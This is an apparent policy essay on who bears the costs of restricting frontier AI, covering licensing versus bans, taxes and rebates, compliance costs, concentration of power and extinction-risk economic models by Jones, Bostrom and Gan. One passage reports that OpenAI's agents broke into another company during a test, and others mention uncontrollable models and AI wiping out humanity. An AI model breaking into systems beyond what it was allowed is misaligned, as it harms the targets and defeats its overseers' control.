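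American law treats other risky things in roughly this way. Almost any adult can get a driving licence, although road accidents kill about 40,000 people a year, or about one for every 6,000 drivers. Most of the people at risk also benefit from being able to drive, and one bad driver can kill only a limited number of people.

Buying a gun from a dealer requires a background check, even though the Constitution protects gun ownership. Congress has also banned a central federal register of gun owners, so a check need not lead to a permanent government list. The rules for explosives are stricter, and most buyers need a federal licence or permit. One buyer could destroy a building, and the rule burdens few people because few have a use for dynamite.

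An ordinary chatbot is more like a car, because a huge number of people benefit from it and most misuse does limited harm. A model that can hack into a power company is closer to dynamite. The comparison supports strict checks on a few capabilities, but not requiring everyone who wants help with an email to get a licence.

Some people reject this reasoning because it lets the government burden a harmless person whenever the total benefits are large enough. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a compromise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): a society may forbid actions that are too risky, but it should compensate the people this disadvantages, such as an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. An AI developer could similarly compensate a researcher who fails a check by giving them the results of a security scan instead of access to the model.

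The reply is strongest when developers are the ones objecting. A user who has to show a passport is usually harmless and is restricted because of what somebody else might do. But a company that trains a model it may not be able to control is creating the risk itself, so it can dispute the size of the risk but can't complain that it is being restricted for someone else's crimes.

### Would an open ban be more honest?

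Some critics would rather have an outright ban than a licence that hardly anyone can get. To pass a ban, legislators have to say what they are prohibiting, vote for it as a ban and explain why nobody may do it, so voters know whom to blame. With an unobtainable licence, they can claim to support innovation while an official quietly refuses every application. A ban on training above a certain size would also give officials no favours to hand out and require no records of what users ask.

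The law of prior restraint may give legislators who want to ban AI development a reason to call the ban a licence. Mark and Scher warn that if AI counts as speech, a ban on developing it could face the severe test from the Pentagon Papers case, while a licence with proper safeguards would have a better chance of being upheld.

However, this argument applies only to licences that are disguised bans. If officials intend to approve careful applicants and do so, the licence is not deceptive and leaves more people free than a ban would. An open ban can also be vague, as the broad definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows.

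A ban doesn't have to be debated again once it has passed. The open prohibition of marijuana that replaced the old tax in 1970 lasted for decades. Congress could give a licensing scheme much of a ban's openness by requiring the authority to publish how many applications it expects to approve and how many it has approved, and by making the scheme expire unless Congress renews it.

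## Who bears the cost of restricted access?

A restriction on access to frontier AI can respect everyone's rights and still burden some people far more than others. The people who lose most are often harmless, and who they are depends on whether access is licensed, rationed or taxed.

| Instrument | Who loses most | Could money make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on use | People with little money | Largely, if they get some of the revenue back |
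| Vetting | Skilled people without credentials or an employer | Only partly, because they need the tool itself |
| Licence for developers | Newcomers, and customers who would have bought from them | Help with fees would keep some newcomers in business |
| Export rule | Foreign users | In theory, but the government that restricts them has little reason to pay |
| Pause in development | People who are ill or poor now | Not for those who die before it ends |

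Organisations known to officials got access first in 2026, both when the Commerce Department eased its order to Anthropic and when OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Foreigners are further disadvantaged because they can't vote in the country that restricts their access. Legislators in Washington hear from American companies about lost sales, but they rarely hear from foreign users, such as a Brazilian hospital that has lost its supplier.

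None of the proposed American taxes on AI is in force yet, so the best evidence on who would pay comes from taxes on other products.

### When can a tax help the people who pay it?

Taxes on harmful goods are often regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) found that American adults in households earning under $25,000 a year get 200 calories a day from sugary drinks, compared with 117 in households earning over $75,000.

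At a typical tax of one cent an ounce, someone in the poorer group would pay about $63 a year and someone in the richer group about $37, if nobody drank less. Those amounts are 0.3% of a $20,000 income and less than 0.04% of a $100,000 income.

Economists can still defend the tax on sugary drinks because some of the harm falls on the people who drink them. They may not know how bad sugar is for them, or may drink more than they mean to. Economists call harm that people do to themselves by mistake an internality. The tax costs these people money, but it improves their health if it makes them drink less.

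The poor may benefit more than the rich from cutting back on sugary drinks when a tax raises the price. *Sin Taxes* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2023) estimates that the poorest households overvalue these drinks by about 1.1 cents an ounce and the richest by about 0.8 cents. Both groups cut back to a similar extent when the price rises, so the poorer group avoids more harm. In the paper's model, a tax of one to two cents an ounce leaves the average household better off at every income level. According to *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2019), greater concern for the poor can justify a higher tax if poorer buyers make bigger mistakes or respond more to the price.

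This defence does not work for a tax meant to stop AI from harming third parties. A student who can no longer afford a good model benefits from the reduced danger no more than anyone else, including people who never use AI. Allcott and colleagues point out that when all of society bears the harm, "there is no notion of progressive behavior change".

The tax could still help the poor by preventing attacks that would harm them. An epidemic may kill more people in crowded housing, and a cyberattack may do more damage to a town that can't afford security staff. But the benefit depends on who would have suffered from the prevented attacks, and a tax on use would prevent few attacks.

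### Rebates and public access

The simplest remedy is to return the tax revenue to households in equal shares. In an invented example with equal numbers of rich and poor households, each rich household spends $1,200 a year on AI and each poor one spends $240. A 10% tax collects $120 from the rich household and $24 from the poor one. The government then sends each of them $72, which leaves the poor household $48 better off and the rich one $48 worse off. The tax still raises the price of AI, so it keeps whatever deterrent effect it had.

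An average can hide large losses. A disabled person on a low income who relies on AI all day to read and write might also spend $1,200. He would pay $120 in tax and get back $72. Lockwood and Taubinsky's *Regressive Sin Taxes* shows that targeted transfers can offset a regressive tax when people buy different amounts because of their incomes, but not when the reason is their preferences. A payment based on income would give him the same amount as an equally poor neighbour who never uses AI. A discount for registered disabled users would help but require more paperwork.

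Politicians also have other plans for the money, such as public jobs, and a dollar spent on those can't also go into a rebate.

Public access works better when price isn't the obstacle. A university or public library could give people free but limited use of an ordinary frontier model. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot that gives researchers computing power and other AI resources, some of them donated by companies.

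For restricted models, a public institution could also vouch for people who have no employer. A self-taught security researcher might work on a university's machines, under its supervision, after a background check. The university would need to know how far it would be liable if he misused the model. Without clear liability rules, most institutions would probably sponsor only people with the credentials that developers already accept.

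### Can newcomers afford to comply?

Much of the cost of complying with a licence does not depend on the size of the company. A developer needs lawyers, a safety team and an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in annual sales, but 20% at one with $100 million. The larger company can spread the cost over more customers, so it needs a smaller price rise to cover it.

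American banking, where every new bank needs a charter, gives some idea of how much this matters. Investors founded more than 2,000 banks between 1990 and 2008, but only seven between 2009 and 2013, after the financial crisis and the stricter rules that followed.

Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2014 that at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks would have happened without any new rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made small banks unprofitable. That leaves at most a quarter of the decline to blame on regulation, which is still a serious loss of competition.

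Supporters of AI licensing reply that a high threshold exempts small firms. The FRONTIER Act, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with billions of dollars in revenue and AI spending. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on somebody else's model would be exempt. A company that wanted to train a frontier model would already need hundreds of millions of dollars, so a licence would not be its main obstacle.

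That answer works for most small firms, but less well for the few that might become serious rivals, because they would face the extra cost just as they began to compete with the incumbents. If a company keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $100 million in sales to pay for $20 million of new duties. It may prefer to stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as a company grows. They could also pay for a newcomer's first audit, which would cost little because so few companies would qualify.

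Some proposals have lower thresholds, such as ControlAI's licence for data centres, which could cover many universities and small cloud companies. Large companies can also influence the rules or learn of them first, as they did with the White House's testing framework.

### Who ends up with the power?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, thinks the greatest cost of restricting AI would be a dangerous concentration of power. His argument in Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, goes like this:

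1. A powerful AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm.
2. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a limited service.
3. Employees of the developer still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one.
4. Their lead therefore grows, and everyone else falls further behind.
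5. Other people who want power will try to steal the model, bribe someone who has it, or take over the companies and government offices that control it.

Howard warns that restricting access would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and that some of the haves could become more powerful than any state. A licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, because it would decide who could build the technology. He would rather regulate high-risk uses and publish powerful models, since most people would use them to create things and protect one another.

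Part of this has happened without a licensing law. Anthropic and OpenAI use their most capable models internally before selling them, and both decide which outsiders may use the versions with fewer safeguards. However, open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, so the have-nots are not nearly as far behind as Howard feared. A law against publishing the weights of advanced models could widen the gap.

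Howard argued in 2023 that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. Howard could answer that a test is a kind of use, but rules about connecting AI to hospitals or power stations would not have prevented the break-in.

The opposing worry is that wide access would give destructive power to people who want to use it. In his slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones compares AI with nuclear weapons, which are manageable because they are so rare. His example for AI is a Covid-like virus ten times as lethal that takes three weeks to cause symptoms. According to Gilson (2026), Jones regards such a virus in the wrong hands as one of two worst cases, the other being a superintelligent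 AI that wipes out humanity by itself.

If only one person in ten million were willing to use a weapon that could kill everyone, giving it to all eight billion people would arm about 800 people willing to use it. One attacker would be enough, however good most people's intentions are. But limiting the weapon to five companies requires trusting their managers, their staff and the governments that can give them orders.

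The disagreement is partly about whether more defenders can make up for more attackers. In cybersecurity they often can, because one person's browser fix protects everyone who installs it. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, expects security to depend on spreading defensive AI widely, and fears that licensed verifiers would slow that spread. He still thinks identity checks for the most sensitive capabilities are worth considering. In biology, the case for wide release is much weaker, because a million people with a good model can't quickly replace a missing vaccine factory.

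Howard's objection applies more to vetting customers and banning open weights, which leave the developer with the full model, than to a ceiling on training, which limits what the developer can build. Such a ceiling can reduce the power of those with full access, provided it also binds governments.

### How much risk is growth worth?

A pause or a severe ceiling could also cost everyone the income that more advanced AI would have brought. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it much richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, consumption per person grows by 10% a year while people use the AI, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones chose 10% to be generous to AI, since American growth has averaged about 2%, and admits that the 1% is made up.

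He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. Society should carry on for as long as

*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is that ratio and *g* is the growth rate. At the start, 1% × 6 is 6%, which is less than 10%, so the growth is worth the risk. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more valuable by comparison. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

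How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
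| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The same facts about AI can justify 40 years of use or less than three, depending on how much people care about being richer. If the yearly risk is 2%, the answer in all three versions is to stop at once, because 2% × 6 is 12%, which is more than 10%.

Jones finds values of *γ* above 1 more plausible. A value of 1 or less implies that a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, an implication he calls unappealing. In another set of slides, Jones (2025), he remarks that nobody needs "a 4th flat screen TV".

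Everyone in the model has the same income, but the formula can show how rich and poor might disagree. If *γ* is 2, an American with average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much, up to 0.8%. The poorer person should accept more risk because extra income would improve their life more, not because their life is worth less. A pause that suits rich countries may therefore be too long for poor ones, assuming the growth would reach them.

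### Adding longer lives

AI might also cure diseases, which changes Jones's results a great deal. In his second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking, first if death rates stay the same and then if AI cuts them from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
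|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the two lower rows, halving deaths matters far more than making everyone infinitely rich. Extra consumption soon adds little to people's wellbeing, but a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying because of AI.

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about future generations is more cautious about AI if it brings no medical gains, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. Medical gains can change this because future people would live longer too, and in one version of the model the planner accepts an extinction risk of over 90%. That result depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, a method many philosophers reject.

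Jones's figures can also be used to roughly estimate the harm from delay. If growth of 10% starts a year late and the economy grows by 2% in the meantime, consumption will be about 8% lower in every later year. Since *v* is 6, that loss is as bad as a 1.3% chance of death. If AI would also have halved the death rate, a year's delay adds another 0.5% chance of dying. On these assumptions, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 1.8 percentage points.

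The 0.5% already includes the lives that earlier cures would have saved, so adding a separate estimate of those deaths would count them twice. The same mistake is easy to make with a single drug. If a restriction delays a drug by six months and 500 people die who would have lived, the loss is $5 billion at $10 million a life. Adding the drug's lost sales would be double counting, because patients would have been paying for those same extra years. Adding the value of the scientific discovery behind the drug would be too, except for the value of its other uses.

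In Jones's original model, society can use the AI or stop, but it can't wait while researchers make the AI safer. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds that option. A correction to its code in August 2025 changed the best choice in certain cases from no pause to some pause.

Society can also pay for safety directly. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives examples in which a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid quite small risks of extinction. These studies suggest that the cost of a modest restriction is bearable, provided the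 restriction reduces the risk.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how societies tend to put more weight on safety as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner has used this to argue that faster growth can sometimes be safer, because people can afford more protection sooner.

### Who dies waiting?

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligent AI might cure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to argue that refusing to build such an AI is also dangerous. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a risky operation and an illness that will eventually kill him.

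Bostrom first assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, building it raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Few people would accept a 97% chance of dying soon for a small chance of living for centuries, so a higher average lifespan doesn't make the risk acceptable. Bostrom therefore adds safety research, a preference for earlier benefits, and the assumption that each extra year is worth a little less than the last to his model. Many of his results then favour a delay of months or a few years. He often finds it best to develop the AI quickly and pause just before full use, when researchers can study the finished system.

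Old, sick and poor people would generally want a shorter delay than young, healthy and well-off people. A 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer AI and still expect to benefit from it, but most 85-year-olds can't. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to shorten the best delay.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent and complains that racing ahead endangers his own chance of reaching 65. Others fear that people will quote Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as if it settled policy. Bostrom replied in the paper's forum discussion that he was examining only one moral view, which counts people who already exist, and that he would not endorse that view by itself. His paper also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work into secret military projects.

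His figure is easy to misuse against milder restrictions. Putting GPT-5.6 on sale at once, rather than limiting it to selected partners for 13 days, would have saved hardly any of the roughly 2.2 million people who died in that time. New medicines need years of trials, and researchers could still use other models. When Fable's filters block a biologist's request, an older model answers it. The biologist loses the difference between the two models, plus the time spent applying for fuller access.

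Customers could lose much more under a plan that diverts computing power to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a laboratory that must keep the danger below a monthly ceiling while reaching each milestone at most a year late. The laboratory first uses all its chips for safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Under Gan's main assumption about how productive safety research is, the version with the smallest loss to customers takes 7.5 months of research, and they lose 4.1% of the value of five years' service.

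In a version where both promises still hold when safety research is less productive, customers lose 13% and the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for the first two years, so a business that depended on the laboratory might fail before the three years of service begin.

### What would a fair accounting measure?

A fair accounting would compare each restriction with what people would have done without it. It would need at least these figures:

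- how much worse off users were with the next-best model, by income, country and size of organisation
- how many honest applicants a vetting programme refused, and how many never applied
- what compliance cost companies of different sizes, and how many potential rivals gave up
- how long the restriction delayed useful research, as distinct from moving it to another model
- how much it reduced the danger, and for whom

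Most of these figures do not exist. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their conditions for trusted access but not their refusal rates. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what Fable's users lost in the 19 days after the June order, although the sudden shutdown would let economists compare the users' work before and after it. The models of Jones and Gan depend most on the yearly risk of extinction and the productivity of safety research, which are assumptions nobody has been able to test.

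Some of the gaps in the evidence would be easy to fill. A developer could report refusals by country and type of applicant without naming anyone, and a licensing authority could publish what each company spent on compliance. Estimating how many companies were never founded because they would have needed a licence is much harder, and would take years of comparison with countries that had no such rule.
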